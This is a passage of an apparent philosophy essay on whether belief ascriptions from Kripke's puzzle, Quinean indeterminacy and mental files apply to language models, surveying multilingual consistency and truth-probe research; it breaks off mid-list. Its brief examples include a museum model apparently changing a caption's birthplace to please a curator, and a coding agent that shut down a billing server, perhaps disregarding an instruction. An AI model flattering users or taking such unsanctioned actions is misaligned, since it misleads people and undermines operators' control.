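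Kripke's other example shows that even this would not be enough. Peter learns that a man called Paderewski was a famous pianist, and he assents to "Paderewski had musical talent." Later he hears about a Polish prime minister called Paderewski. He doubts that politicians are musical, assumes this is a different man with the same name, and assents to "Paderewski had no musical talent." In fact, the pianist and the prime minister were the same man. Disquotation alone therefore implies that Peter believes that Paderewski had musical talent and also believes that he had none.

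A language model could be in a similar position within a single language. It might give different answers about Paderewski's musical talent if one prompt mentions a recital and another a cabinet meeting, even though both use the same name. An evaluator who records only the name would miss that the answer depends on the context.

### Four ways out

Salmon accepts that Pierre has contradictory beliefs. Holding contradictory beliefs is usually a failure of rationality, but Pierre has an excellent excuse because, like the ancient astronomer on the Russellian view, he holds them under different guises and can't tell that they conflict. We then have to give up the stronger disquotational principle to avoid contradicting ourselves, and Salmon argues that we have independent reason to do so. If Pierre considers a question carefully and decides in favour of an answer, he believes that answer. But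 if he decides against an answer, this shows only that he believes the opposite, and he may also believe the answer under a guise he doesn't recognise.

This reply keeps our ordinary practice of inferring beliefs from what people say. But if we accept it, we can no longer infer from a report of contradictory beliefs that the believer has made a mistake. An evaluator who finds contradictory answers in a model's output would need to know whether the model was in Pierre's position before criticising its reasoning.

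Other philosophers blame disquotation. Robert Brandom separates two ideas in it. He accepts that sincere assertion is very strong evidence of a belief with the content asserted, but thinks that we may not be able to report this belief by repeating the speaker's words when they include names. Jacobson-Horowitz (2005), in *Disquotation and Proper Names*, agrees that disquotation fails for names, but argues that Brandom explains only why Pierre didn't realise that his names stood for one city. To explain why it fails, she uses Brian Loar's variant of the story, in which Pierre says both "Londres est jolie" and "London is pretty." Loar thinks that Pierre then has two beliefs, as different as a belief about Paris and a belief about Rio. If so, the report "Pierre believes that London is pretty" leaves out the difference, and disquotation never captures the full content of a belief that someone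 expresses with a name.

*Kripke's Principle of Disquotation and the Epistemology of Belief Ascription* goes further and argues that we have no principled justification for attributing either belief to Pierre. This is hard to accept because his French and English remarks are each quite ordinary on their own. Rejecting disquotation may not remove the puzzle, either. According to The Logic Museum's list of replies to Kripke, David Sosa held that similar cases can arise without disquotation.

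The third proposal concerns translation. Cristian Constantinescu argued that a translation must preserve the way a speaker thinks of a thing, so "London" is not a good translation of Pierre's "Londres". Laurence Goldstein, in *Translating Utterances, Reporting Beliefs*, accepts the usual translation but denies that we can simply put it into a belief report, because people express their beliefs only roughly. Pierre may have meant that the parts of London he had seen in pictures were pretty, which is consistent with his view of the streets where he now lives. If he did mean the whole city both times, Goldstein accepts that Pierre's beliefs are inconsistent and that he generalised badly from a few examples.

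Goldstein is surely right that a faithful report sometimes has to be longer than the original sentence. If Pierre found out the truth and said in French that one can be in Londres and London at the same time, a good Irish translation would have to explain that these are the city's names in French and English. But Goldstein's solution depends on London having pretty parts and ugly parts. In another version by Kripke, Pierre says in French that Platon was bald and later guesses in English that Plato was not. These remarks can't be reconciled by taking them to be about different parts of Plato's head.

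The remaining possibility is that context decides whether a report is true. On Crimmins and Perry's theory, each report can be true in a conversation that picks out the right notion of the city. But when someone tells the whole story and then asks whether Pierre believes that London is pretty, the conversation doesn't pick out either the notion he formed in France or the one he formed in England, which may be why no answer sounds right. Kent Bach suggested in 1997 that a belief report need not specify exactly what someone believes. If that is right, "Peter believes that Paderewski had musical talent" only narrows down what Peter believes, and a fuller report would add that he was thinking of the pianist.

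Kripke said he had no firm view about the solution. He also warned that redescribing the facts, for instance by saying that Pierre thinks the city he calls "Londres" is pretty, doesn't solve the puzzle, because the question is whether Pierre believes that *London* is pretty. An evaluator usually has a more modest aim, such as finding out how a model will answer French tourists. A report that includes the language, the name and the rest of the prompt will serve that aim well even if Kripke's question has no answer.

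### Does a model assent to anything?

All this assumes that the speaker is competent, reflective and sincere. A language model may fail to meet any of these conditions.

*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) gives a reason to doubt that models are competent. It argues that their outputs mean nothing if they have no intentions. On its account, a speaker's intentions settle what an ambiguous word means on a given occasion, and even a word's standing meaning depends on conventions, which exist only because speakers reliably converge on an interpretation. Green replied to Bender and colleagues that we shouldn't confuse what a speaker means with what words mean, and that reply applies here too.

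But disquotation requires more than meaningful words. Salmon defines a normal speaker of a language as someone who takes each of its ordinary sentences to express what it in fact expresses. Green's own Swahili sentence meant that the dog barks, but he didn't take it to mean that, so we can't infer that he believed it. A model might be competent with some words and not with others. The pharmacy's model called a drug safe if and only if a regulator had approved it. We shouldn't apply disquotation to its sentence "The drug is safe", even if we can apply it to "The drug comes in tablets."

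Reflection is easier to provide. The invented model has to answer at once, but an evaluator could let it write out its reasoning first. This may change the belief she is trying to measure, since Smolin and Wilder found that different stretches of reasoning led a model to different estimates. Chalmers also cites evidence that the reasoning a model writes down often misrepresents how it reached its answer, so a long explanation doesn't prove that the model considered the question as described.

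Sincerity rules out acting, and language models are very good at playing roles. If a prompt asks a model to speak as a Victorian clergyman, nobody would infer that it believes what the clergyman says about the age of the earth. The helpful assistant is also a persona, a character that a model produces and that can recur across many conversations. But even if every answer belongs to some persona, it doesn't seem to follow that a model is never sincere. An actor playing a museum guide may believe what he says about the paintings, although his performance is poor evidence that he does. To get better evidence, an evaluator can ask a model where George Eliot was born and have it answer as an assistant, as a tour guide and as a character in a play. An answer that stays the same across roles is better evidence of belief than one that appears in only one role.

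Sampling raises a different problem, because a random draw decides which answer counts as the model's assent. Suppose we put the invented question about George Eliot to two fresh instances, one in French and one in English. At the invented rates of 81 and 96 percent yeses, the probability that the answers conflict is:

0.81 × 0.04 + 0.19 × 0.96 ≈ 0.21

A single conflict of this kind is no evidence that changing the language made a difference, because two answers in French would conflict even more often, with probability 2 × 0.81 × 0.19, or about 0.31. The evaluator has to compare the rates before treating the model as a case like Pierre's. She might also follow the wording of Kripke's stronger principle, which mentions a disposition to assent and not just one act. A model that answers yes 96 percent of the time plausibly has such a disposition, while one that answers yes 58 percent of the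 time hardly does.

Training on people's rankings of replies may also reward a model for pleasing the user. If the rankers share a false belief, a false answer can score higher than a true one. Even a true answer is not sincere in the required sense if the model gives it only because the user seems to want it. Chalmers points out that this stage of training also rewards true answers. We can test whether a model's answer depends on what the user wants by varying what the user wants. After the curator said she would love to show another local woman, the museum's model wrote that Mary Ann Evans was born in Kent. If a curator in Norfolk made the same remark and the model wrote "Norfolk", we should not treat either caption as assent.

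Salmon counts a person's assent to a sentence as sincere only if it appropriately results from believing what the person takes the sentence to express. This makes disquotation almost true by definition, since a sincere speaker already has the belief. But an evaluator can't check that a model's answer was sincere without some independent evidence of what the model believes. We normally presume that other people are sincere unless we have reason to doubt it. For a model, repeated tests with different roles and incentives have to partly replace that presumption.

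### When the model knows that the names belong together

Pierre would take back one of his statements, or at least hesitate, once someone convinced him that Londres is London. But Nishida and colleagues' results for Pythia-12B suggest that a language model may say that Mary Ann Evans wrote as George Eliot and still give a different birthplace for each name.

Kripke discusses a speaker who assents to "Jones is a doctor" but not to "Jones is a physician". Someone who understands both words could correct this by thinking about it, so the speaker must be confused, and we can't use disquotation until the confusion is gone. Pierre is different because he understands both names and lacks only a piece of information. An instance that has just stated that George Eliot and Mary Ann Evans are the same woman isn't missing any such information. If it then says that George Eliot was born in Warwickshire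 and Mary Ann Evans was not, it has either made a plain logical mistake or failed to reflect on what it is saying, and neither is a version of Kripke's puzzle.

If the conflicting answers come from separate conversations, no single instance has put the claims together. The model may still be able to link the two names when asked. An evaluator can find out more by first having the model state who Mary Ann Evans was and then asking where Evans was born. If its answers under the two names now agree, the model was a little like Pierre, except that it needed a reminder instead of new information. If they still disagree, the evaluator should not apply disquotation to either answer.

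### Too many good translations

Even when we translate French in the ordinary way, every report of Pierre's beliefs seems wrong. The philosopher W. V. Quine argued for a more radical thesis, the indeterminacy of translation, in his 1960 book *Word and Object*. He thought that quite different translations of a language could all fit the evidence, with no further fact about which was correct.

Quine imagines a linguist among people whose language no outsider has ever learned. A rabbit runs past and someone says "Gavagai." The linguist writes down "rabbit", but the word might instead mean "undetached rabbit part", or "rabbit stage", which is a short slice of a rabbit's life. Whenever a rabbit is present, so are its parts and one of its stages, so pointing can't show which of these the word means. The linguist could ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one, but she would first have to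 translate the local word for "same", and a different translation of that word could make the answers fit "rabbit part" as well. *What Is It That You Don't Understand?* (2026) compares her position to that of engineers trying to find out what a machine's representations stand for.

This can happen with a language model. Suppose its language contains only the names of three writers and of the counties where they were born. The middle column below gives the ordinary interpretation of each expression, and the last column gives a rival one that moves every reference along by one writer.

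| Expression | Ordinary interpretation | Shifted interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| "George Eliot" | George Eliot | Charlotte Brontë |
| "Charlotte Brontë" | Charlotte Brontë | Thomas Hardy |
| "Thomas Hardy" | Thomas Hardy | George Eliot |
| "was born in Warwickshire" | true of George Eliot | true of Charlotte Brontë |
| "was born in Yorkshire" | true of Charlotte Brontë | true of Thomas Hardy |
| "was born in Dorset" | true of Thomas Hardy | true of George Eliot |

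"George Eliot was born in Warwickshire" is true on both interpretations. On the shifted one, the name refers to Brontë, and the rest of the sentence is true of Brontë. "George Eliot was born in Yorkshire" is false on both, because on the shifted interpretation it would be true only if Brontë were Hardy. In general, if f is the function that shifts each writer to the next, F is the set of people a predicate is true of, and f[F] is the set we get by shifting everyone in F, then:

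f(a) is in f[F] ↔ a is in F

So every sentence that combines a name with a predicate keeps its truth value. The same works for relations: "Charlotte Brontë was born before George Eliot" stays true if we let "was born before" hold between two shifted writers whenever it ordinarily holds between the originals. Sentences with "everyone" and "someone" also keep their truth values, because the shift pairs each writer with exactly one writer. We therefore can't determine from the model's answers which interpretation is right.

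Whether the interpretations attribute different beliefs to the model depends on what propositions are. On the shifted interpretation, "was born in Warwickshire" stands for the property of being the writer that f assigns to someone born in Warwickshire. Brontë has this property in exactly the possible worlds where Eliot was born in Warwickshire, so if propositions are sets of possible worlds, both interpretations attribute the same belief. On a Russellian view they attribute different beliefs, because one proposition contains Eliot and the other contains Brontë.

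### Charity

Davidson extended Quine's problem from translation to belief. What people say depends both on what their words mean and on what they believe, so an interpreter who knows neither can't work out one from the other. He proposed that interpreters should be charitable and assume that a speaker is mostly right and mostly rational by the interpreter's own standards. If a stranger says the same few words each time it starts to rain, we assume that she is correctly remarking on the rain, and can then start to translate.

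Interpreters need charity about desires as well. Suppose the invented model takes bets on whether George Eliot was born in Warwickshire. It wins r points if she was and loses one point if she wasn't, and it accepts whenever r is greater than one third. We can explain this by giving it a credence of 0.75 and assuming that a point is worth the same to it either way, because:

0.75 × r > 0.25 × 1 exactly when r > 1/3

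But we could also give it a credence of 0.5 and say that points are worth three times as much to it if she was born in Warwickshire:

0.5 × 3r > 0.5 × 1 exactly when r > 1/3

The two interpretations predict the same choice for every value of r, so no bet of this kind can show which credence the model has. Charity favours 0.75, since it would be bizarre to care more about points because of where a novelist was born. (Smolin and Wilder's method also needs an assumption of this sort if it is to measure credences in absolute terms.)

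Charity does not rule out the shifted references, because every sentence keeps its truth value and the model is right just as often on both interpretations. Charity can also mislead an interpreter. Kripke imagines that the animals where the linguist is working look exactly like rabbits but belong to another species. If the linguist translates "gavagai" as "rabbit", she will count the speakers' remarks as true, but her translation will be wrong. Koch's example of Martha makes a similar point about names. The only thing Martha has heard about Obama is false. Interpreting her as thinking of somebody else would make her more accurate, but it would not be a better interpretation.

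### Indeterminacy and thought logs

*Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?*, an abstract for a 2026 conference, uses these problems to argue against thought logging, Chalmers's proposal to list an AI system's attitudes over time. Interpretationists hold that the best interpretation of a system settles what it believes. If they are right and several incompatible interpretations are equally good, there is no unique series of beliefs and desires for the log to record. Its contents will then depend on choices the interpreters made before they started. In the betting example, one log would record a credence of 0.75 and another a credence of 0.5.

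This would matter in practice because we want to use such logs to decide whether a system is trustworthy, which seems to depend on what it believes and wants. The abstract proposes either giving up interpretationism or finding stricter constraints on interpretation, and doesn't conclude that thought logging is useless.

One way to constrain interpretation more tightly is to give interpreters access to the model's computation, as Chalmers would but Quine and Davidson did not. In the betting example, researchers could look for a quantity inside the model that guides its bets, and check whether the same quantity guides its answers when no points are at stake. If it did, and its value fitted a credence of 0.75, the story about a strange desire for points would be much less plausible. However, the computation alone can't rule out the shifted references. There are no writers' names in a complete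 list of the weights, so we can interpret the same numbers as representing either Eliot or Brontë.

To rule out the shifted interpretation, we need facts about what lies outside the model. Many theories of mental content hold that a state represents whatever it carries information about or whatever normally causes it. The model uses the name "George Eliot" as it does because of texts by people who were writing about Eliot, not Brontë, which seems to be a good reason to reject the shifted interpretation. Hilary Putnam objected to replies of this kind that we could reinterpret the word "cause" as well. Lewis answered that the causal connection itself fixes what the name refers to, however we interpret the word "cause". His answer is convincing, but causes won't always single out one interpretation, because a rabbit's undetached parts arguably cause everything the rabbit causes. Chalmers adds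 that information works less well for abstract concepts such as addition or democracy. For these, he says, theorists tend to appeal to how a system uses a representation, which often leaves the content indeterminate.

Lewis also suggested preferring interpretations that use natural contents. Natural properties mark real similarities between things and are not arbitrary combinations. Being a rabbit is more natural than being an undetached rabbit part, and being born in Warwickshire is far more natural than being the writer that f assigns to someone born there. This explains why the rival interpretations seem perverse. But we should be careful about using our own sense of what is natural to interpret a machine. The pharmacy's evaluator might have relied on hers and reported that the model believed the drug was safe, since safety matters much more to us than a regulator's paperwork. She discovered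 otherwise only by testing what the model inferred.

Finally, we may be able to live with some indeterminacy. Davidson compared rival interpretations to temperature scales. A room at 20 degrees Celsius is at 68 degrees Fahrenheit, and both figures are correct. But we have to avoid claims that depend on the choice of scale, such as the claim that a day at 20 degrees Celsius is twice as warm as a day at 10, since in Fahrenheit the figures are 68 and 50. The shifted references are similarly harmless as long as an interpreter applies the whole scheme consistently and doesn't combine the ordinary meaning of a name from one scheme with the shifted meaning of a predicate from the other.

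The coding agent that shut down the billing server may not have realised which machine it was shutting down, or it may have known and not cared about the instruction. Both interpretations may fit the log of that session, but unlike Celsius and Fahrenheit readings of the same temperature, they imply different things about what the agent would have done if someone had labelled the machine "billing server". The company can find out by putting that label on a test machine.

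## Do multilingual models hold the same beliefs in every language?

An evaluator can translate a model's French answer correctly and still be wrong to assume that the model would give the same answer in English. The invented model, for example, answers yes to the question about George Eliot less often in French than in English. A single report can cover both languages if the same state lies behind the answers in both, but it has to mention the language if the language of the prompt changes the state.

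### Asking a model to translate its own question

A bad translation can make a model look inconsistent when it has simply answered two different questions. To avoid this, Ohmer, Bruni and Hupkes (2023), in *Separating form and meaning*, had a model translate the questions itself. They call what they measure multisense consistency, after Frege's senses, although they count any rewording that keeps the meaning as a new sense. The procedure has four steps:

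1. Ask the model a set of questions and record its answers.
2. Have the model translate or paraphrase each question.
3. Ask it the new versions in fresh requests.
4. Work out the share of questions for which the two answers mean the same.

In step 2 the model itself treats the two versions as equivalent, unlike Pierre, who couldn't have translated "Londres" as "London". The answers can be consistent without being true, as when a model names Marrakesh as the capital of Morocco in both English and German.

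In this first study, a version of GPT-3.5 judged whether pairs of sentences had the same meaning. The model then translated the task from English into German and Chinese. Its answers matched its English ones in 84 percent of cases for German and 76 percent for Chinese.

*From Form(s) to Meaning* (Ohmer, Bruni and Hupkes, 2024), a larger study of GPT-3.5, added Italian, Dutch and Swedish, along with English paraphrases. The researchers also asked each English question twice in the same words to measure how much variation came from sampling. On questions about Olympic medallists in downhill skiing, the answers matched 88.9 percent of the time when the question was repeated but only 61.5 percent of the time when it was paraphrased in English. In one case the model named Brigitte Oertli for the original question and Karin Dedler for the paraphrase. Rewording alone can therefore have a large effect,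 so an evaluator should check the effect of an English paraphrase before attributing a gap to the use of French.

Poor translation by the model does not seem to be the main problem. Native speakers largely approved the translated question templates. For some tasks, the researchers also replaced the model's own translations of the material with existing reference translations. If poor translation were the main problem, this should have raised consistency, but consistency fell in six of seven comparisons.

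A model can also understand every sentence in a task but misunderstand what to do with them. One task was to decide whether a sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. When the model translated only the instructions into German, its answers matched the English ones 57.9 percent of the time. When it translated only the sentences, they matched 88.5 percent of the time. Most of the disagreement on this task therefore came from how the model understood the German instructions, and tells us little about how it understood the sentences. The pattern was reversed on a reading comprehension task, where answers matched 94.1 percent of the time when only the instructions were translated and 84.7 percent when only the passages and questions were.

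### Measurements on newer models

GPT-3.5 is now history, but the problem has not disappeared. *Truth in Contrast* (2026) measures how strongly a model's probabilities favour a claim:

evidence = log(probability of the claim under a factual condition) − log(probability of the claim under a non-factual condition)

Awkward wording may make a sentence improbable under both conditions, and the subtraction removes that effect. The measure reliably separates true claims from false ones in English, but it still does substantially worse in languages with less training text.

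In *Fair Fact-Checking*, Ahmad, Seyedin and colleagues (2026) asked eight open models to judge 1,500 claims true or false in eight languages. Given a random true claim and a random false one, the models on average rated the true one higher 87.0 percent of the time in English and 82.3 percent of the time in the other languages. The gap was widest for small models. Llama 3.2 3B scored 85.7 percent in English but 52.3 percent in Arabic, barely better than the 50 percent expected from guessing.

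For Qwen2.5 32B, the two averages were almost equal, at 88.5 and 87.9 percent, but similar averages don't mean that the verdicts agree on each claim. When the model judged a claim correctly in English, it judged the same claim wrongly in another language about one time in ten. It was right about 77 percent of all claims outside English, so if its verdicts in different languages were unrelated, that error rate would have been 23 percent. The lower rate shows that the verdicts are related, although this may be partly because some claims are easy in any language. None of the eight models is among today's strongest, and the smaller gaps in the larger models suggest that current leading systems would do better.

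A single verdict can't distinguish a firm answer from a nearly even one. *Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs* (2026) therefore describes an experiment with repeated sampling on four models, including Gemma 3 12B and Llama 4 Maverick. For each fact, the experimenters drew ten answers at each of two temperatures, varied the wording, converted the answers into English and compared how often each answer occurred. They used the Jensen-Shannon distance. If P and Q are the shares of each answer in two languages and M is the average of P and Q, then:

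distance(P, Q) = √(½ · D(P, M) + ½ · D(Q, M))

where D(P, M) = Σ P(a) · log₂(P(a)/M(a)), summed over all answers a

The distance is 0 if the shares are identical and 1 if the two languages have no answer in common. For the invented model, it is about 0.21 between English and French and about 0.41 between "George Eliot" and "Mary Ann Evans". These figures treat the percentages as exact, but with only ten or twenty samples, two batches of answers in the same language would also differ a little. An evaluator should therefore measure the distance between such batches too. The experimenters found that the four models' factual answers were systematically unstable across languages.

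Agreement between a model's answers in two languages can also be misleading, because the model may have learned the same fact separately in each. If it is right 90 percent of the time in English and in French, and its successes in the two languages are unrelated, both answers will be right, and so agree, 81 percent of the time. *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge* (2026) deals with this by comparing methods separately on questions where both answers are right, one is right or neither is.

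Shared mistakes are the most informative, because a model is less likely to pick up the same error independently from texts in two languages. In Ohmer and colleagues' experiments, GPT-3.5 was always more consistent when its English answer was right than when it was wrong. Guessing explains some of this, but the difference was larger across wordings and languages than when the researchers repeated the English question. They concluded that the model worked out many of its answers separately for each version of the question.

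Training can make a model's answers agree more across languages, but this agreement doesn't always look like a shared belief. *PolyFact* (von Rad, Arts and colleagues, 2026) compared several training methods using 60,000 facts in 12 languages. The improvement from the method that increased consistency most did not carry over to questions that a model had to answer in its own words. A model whose answers match in one format but not in another may have learned only to match answers in that format.

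Not every study finds a large gap. In *Truth Knows No Language* (2025), 12 models answered professionally translated questions in English, Basque, Catalan, Galician and Spanish, and their truthfulness differed less between languages than the researchers had expected. In 2023, Jirui Qi, Raquel Fernández and Arianna Bisazza published RankC, an early measure of agreement that compares how a model ranks the same possible answers in two languages. If a model ranks Warwickshire first and Kent second in English, but Warwickshire first and Surrey second in French, its top answers match but its rankings only partly agree. Ahmad and colleagues took their 1,500 claims from the dataset that Qi, Fernández and Bisazza built.

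### What languages share inside a model

A network receives different words in French than in English, but it could do much of the processing between input and output in the same way. *Analyzing LLMs' Knowledge Boundary Cognition Across Languages* (Xiao, Chan and colleagues, 2025) supports an account in which the early layers process the input in its own language, the middle layers work in a form close to English or another dominant language, and the final layers convert the result into the language of the answer. In Qwen2.5 7B, probes transferred between languages worst at layer 3, best at layer 19, and less well again in the final layers.

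Chris Wendler and colleagues had found a sign of the middle phase in 2024. In their study, as Ahmad and colleagues report it, the intermediate layers of Llama 2 favoured the English equivalent of the word the model was about to output. This may only mean that the network represents "rouge" and "red" in similar ways and favours the English word because English supplied most of the training text. It doesn't show that the model translates whole sentences.

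Some models share far more features across languages than others. *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares the features that are active when a small model solves the same problem in six languages. In Gemma, 87–96 percent of the features were common to the languages. In Qwen, the share rose from 11–15 percent in earlier layers to 50–62 percent in later ones. In Llama, it was 4–6 percent.

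The comparison included only problems that a model had solved in all six languages, so Llama reached the same correct answers with hardly any features in common. This is a reason not to infer a shared state from matching answers. But the percentages depend partly on how the sparse auto-encoders are trained. A different training method raised the shared portion in another model, Phi, from between 1 and 17 percent to between 9 and 39 percent, although Phi itself had not changed.

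Holding the same belief about a person in every language also depends on whether the model connects that person's names across languages. *On the Entity-Level Alignment in Crosslingual Consistency* (2025) reports that models hardly ever recalled a fact consistently across languages when they failed to match the people or things it concerned. George Eliot has the same name in French and English, so such a failure is unlikely to explain the invented French gap. It could easily affect beliefs about Plato, who is "Platon" in French.

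### Truth probes in a second language

If a model represents truth in the same way in every language, a probe trained on English sentences should also work on their translations. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, used only English sentences to find a truth direction that also separated true from false sentences in German. This is some evidence for a shared representation, but German is close to English and common in training data.

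Xiao and colleagues tested more distant languages with probes trained to recognise questions that rest on a false assumption, such as "When did Google release ChatGPT?" At the best layer, a probe trained on English was 89 percent accurate in English and 79 percent accurate in Khmer. Probes trained on Khmer carried over to other languages much better. The researchers suggest that the information a probe uses in Khmer is also present in English, while some of what it uses in English is missing in Khmer. They closed most of the gaps by fitting a linear map from one language's activations to another's.

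Detectors for hallucinations, which are confident false statements by a model, show a similar pattern. Alansari, Alkhorasani and Luqman (2026), in *CrossHallu*, trained detectors on the internal activity of six models in English or Arabic. Most worked to some extent in the other language, but always less well than in the training language. *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (2026) reports significant drops in performance when detectors trained on English were used on German, Hindi, Bengali or Urdu. Training on all five languages together largely removed the drop. This is useful in practice but is weaker evidence of a common code, because such a detector can learn a separate cue for each language.

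(Truth directions also vary with the layer, the task and the instructions even in one language, as Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, showed, so a failed transfer doesn't always have to do with language.)

Ahmad and colleagues also asked why a model can answer badly when a probe finds the right answer in its activations. In Arabic, Llama 3.2 3B's verdicts were close to chance, but a probe scored 87.1 percent. They illustrate a possible cause with a very small network. Its representations of claims, simplified to two numbers, are as follows, and its verdict depends only on the first number.

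| Claims | English | Arabic |
|---|---|---|
| True | (2, 1) and (2, −1) | (4, 7) and (6, 7) |
| False | (−2, 1) and (−2, −1) | (4, 3) and (6, 3) |

The first number separates true from false in English, but the second does in Arabic, and the network doesn't use the second number when giving a verdict. Subtracting (5, 5) from each Arabic pair and then rotating the result 90 degrees clockwise moves (4, 7) to (2, 1), and every other Arabic pair also moves to the position of an English one. The network's usual way of reading the first number then works for both languages.

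The researchers tried the same correction on the real models. For each language, they estimated a shift and a rotation from 750 claims and tested them on the other 750. Llama 3.2 3B's score in Arabic rose from 52.3 to 84.1 percent. A rotation can't add information about a claim, so the information must already have been in the activations, but the model wasn't using it. When the researchers shuffled the pairing of claims before estimating the rotations, the average score outside English fell far below that of the unaltered models.

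The correction doesn't always help much. It raised DeepSeek 67B's score in Arabic only from 64.2 to 65.8 percent. Across all models, the researchers attribute a little under half of the average gap to models failing to use information they have, and the rest to their having weaker information. Disagreement between languages therefore has no single explanation, and an evaluator has to look at the particular case.

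### A fact stored under one language

A model may learn a fact from texts in one language and be unable to use it in another. Ohmer and colleagues tested for this by asking GPT-3.5, in five languages, when writers were born and where companies had their headquarters. For Dutch writers, its accuracy in Dutch was almost four percentage points higher than its average across the five languages. It also did comparatively better in the other cases where the language of the question matched the writer or company, except with Italian writers. This suggests that the language in which the model learned a fact made some difference. The effect was small, so most of the facts it knew were probably not tied to one language.

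If a model states a fact in Dutch but not in Swedish, an evaluator could ask for it in several other ways in Swedish, including questions that depend on the fact without mentioning it. She could also train a copy of the model on an invented biography in Dutch, then ask about its subject in Swedish. If nothing she tries gets the model to produce the fact in Swedish, and an internal probe that works for other facts in Swedish doesn't find it, the model has a belief when prompted in Dutch and no view when prompted in Swedish.

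This is still one belief, because two beliefs would require a definite and different view in the second language, as with Jack Back and David Guetta. If the model says in Dutch that a poet was born in 1850 and in Swedish that he was born in 1860, and consistently works from 1860 when writing about him in Swedish, an evaluator can reasonably report two beliefs. Chalmers's idea of beliefs relative to a class of prompts suits this case, because we can say in advance which prompts are in Swedish. The report should name the language, since a Dutch reader who saw only "the model believes that he was born in 1860" would expect the model to answer 1860 in Dutch.

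### A shared fact that the model fails to retrieve

Llama 3.2 3B's answers in Arabic look different. The information is inside the model and becomes usable after a shift and a rotation. Ahmad and colleagues also cite work from 2025 which found that models sometimes failed to recall a fact, and sometimes recalled it but failed to convert the answer into the language of the question.

An evaluator can test for this without examining the model's internals by making the knowledge easier to retrieve. For example, she could keep the question in French but use the English form of a name, which has improved consistency in experiments. But the help should not hint at the answer. Xiao and colleagues told Qwen2.5 7B that a question might rest on a false assumption, and its score on Vietnamese questions of that kind rose from about 20 to 44 percent. They interpret this as a sign that the model had been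 failing to use what it knew, but every question in the test rested on a false assumption, so the hint gave away part of the answer. A model that had only become more likely to reject any question's assumptions would also have improved.

If a model answers wrongly in French or Arabic but correctly when given neutral help, it has one belief, not two, and expresses it badly when prompted in those languages. Even that may be too generous for a language in which the model never uses the information without help, because Herrmann and Levinstein require a belief-like state to guide what the model does. If Arabic is such a language, it would be more accurate to say that the belief is available in English but not in Arabic.

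The George Eliot example may also be of this kind. If mentioning in the French question that she wrote *Middlemarch* raised the share of yes answers from 81 to 96 percent, the evaluator could report one belief about her birthplace and add that short French questions elicit it less reliably.

### Words that do not match in meaning

In some cases, both answers are right in their own languages. *Cross-linguistic disagreement as a conflict of semantic alignment norms in multilingual AI* (Mizumoto, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) discusses someone who has never skied but has learned about it from textbooks and videos. In an earlier survey, 19 percent of English speakers said that this person knows how to ski, compared with 68 percent of Japanese speakers asked the usual Japanese translation of the question. In another story, someone gains the ability to sing well by artificial means, without training.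 Here 79 percent of English speakers but only 17 percent of Japanese speakers said that the person knows how to sing well.

One explanation is that the Japanese expression is about how one ought to do something, whereas the English one is closer to being able to do it. The skier has read how one ought to ski, and the singer has an ability without having learned how one ought to sing. The researchers gave both stories to four chatbots in 2024. The table shows the share or number of "yes" answers.

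| | Skiing, English | Skiing, Japanese | Singing, English | Singing, Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 19% | 68% | 79% | 17% |
| Copilot | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Claude 3 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Gemini | 0 of 5 | 5 of 10 | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

Copilot answered as most speakers did in each language. If its Japanese "yes" and English "no" about the skier contradict each other, then so do the answers of most Japanese and English speakers, even though those speakers agree about everything the skier has read and done. It seems better to say that the two sentences express different propositions, so Copilot could accept one and reject the other without contradiction.

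Mizumoto and colleagues hold that the two sentences are correct translations of each other and can still differ in truth value. If so, Kripke's translation principle is false. A defender of the principle can reply that the usual translation is not accurate enough. On either view, an evaluator shouldn't report a Japanese "yes" from Copilot in English as a belief that the person knows how to ski. She could report that Copilot believes the person has learned how one is supposed to ski.

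To test whether a disagreement is of this kind, she can ask in both languages about the facts behind the disputed word, such as whether the person has read the instructions, could describe a turn and could get down a slope without falling. If the answers differ only on "knows how to", the difference probably lies in the word. She should also try similar stories. When the researchers replaced skiing with swimming, Copilot said no in Japanese all five times, so it may not have been following a Japanese concept.

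ChatGPT-4o and Copilot gave different answers even though both ran on GPT-4o. The researchers attribute this to differences in later training, though text that a company adds before the user's question might also contribute. When the researchers told the chatbots that their English and Japanese answers conflicted, Copilot admitted an inconsistency but did not always correct it the same way. Gemini sometimes defended giving different answers, but its reasons also varied. If a chatbot's concept really differed between languages, we would hope for a more consistent defence.

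### Answers for a presumed audience

The language of a question is also a clue to who is asking. When asked which number to call in an emergency, a model might answer 112 in French and 911 in English because it assumes that the French speaker is in France and the English speaker is in the United States. Mizumoto and colleagues set aside questions such as which sport is the most popular, since the expected answer varies with culture rather than with the meaning of a word.

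The evaluator can test this by stating where the person is. If the model answers 112 for Lyon and 911 for Chicago in both French and English, it has the same beliefs about the two cities in each language. The original question left out the place, and the model assumed a different one in each language. Questions used to compare languages should therefore state any place or date that affects the answer.

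A model might also change its answer to please its readers, as the museum's model may have done when it wrote "Kent" for the curator. Suppose a model says in French that Clément Ader made the first aeroplane flight and in English that the Wright brothers did. The evaluator could ask it in English to write an article for a French magazine, and in French to write one for an American magazine. If the answer depends on the magazine's readers rather than the language of the request, the original two answers don't justify reporting two beliefs. She would have to find out what the model says when it has no reason to prefer either country, such as when checking dates for a museum in Japan.

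## What a stable mode of presentation requires

A language model might answer questions about George Eliot through one mode of presentation, through two, or through a new one in every conversation. Philosophers use a test from Frege's puzzle to tell whether a thinker has two modes of presentation at one moment. The test doesn't show whether she thinks of something the same way on Tuesday as on Monday, or whether a model thinks of the novelist the same way in two conversations.

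### Mental files

François Recanati and other philosophers describe modes of presentation as mental files. A mental file stands for one object and contains what the thinker takes to be true of it. If you hear that Ines is a dentist and later that Ines keeps bees, both pieces of information go into your file on Ines. The file can be about her even if everything in it is false, as with Martha's file on Obama.

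The comparison suggests five conditions for thinking of an object in one stable way:

1. The thinker uses the same vehicle each time. A vehicle is whatever carries the content, as ink carries the content of a written sentence.
2. What she learns about the object on one occasion is available on the next, without an extra premise saying that it is the same object.
3. The vehicle guides her inferences and actions.
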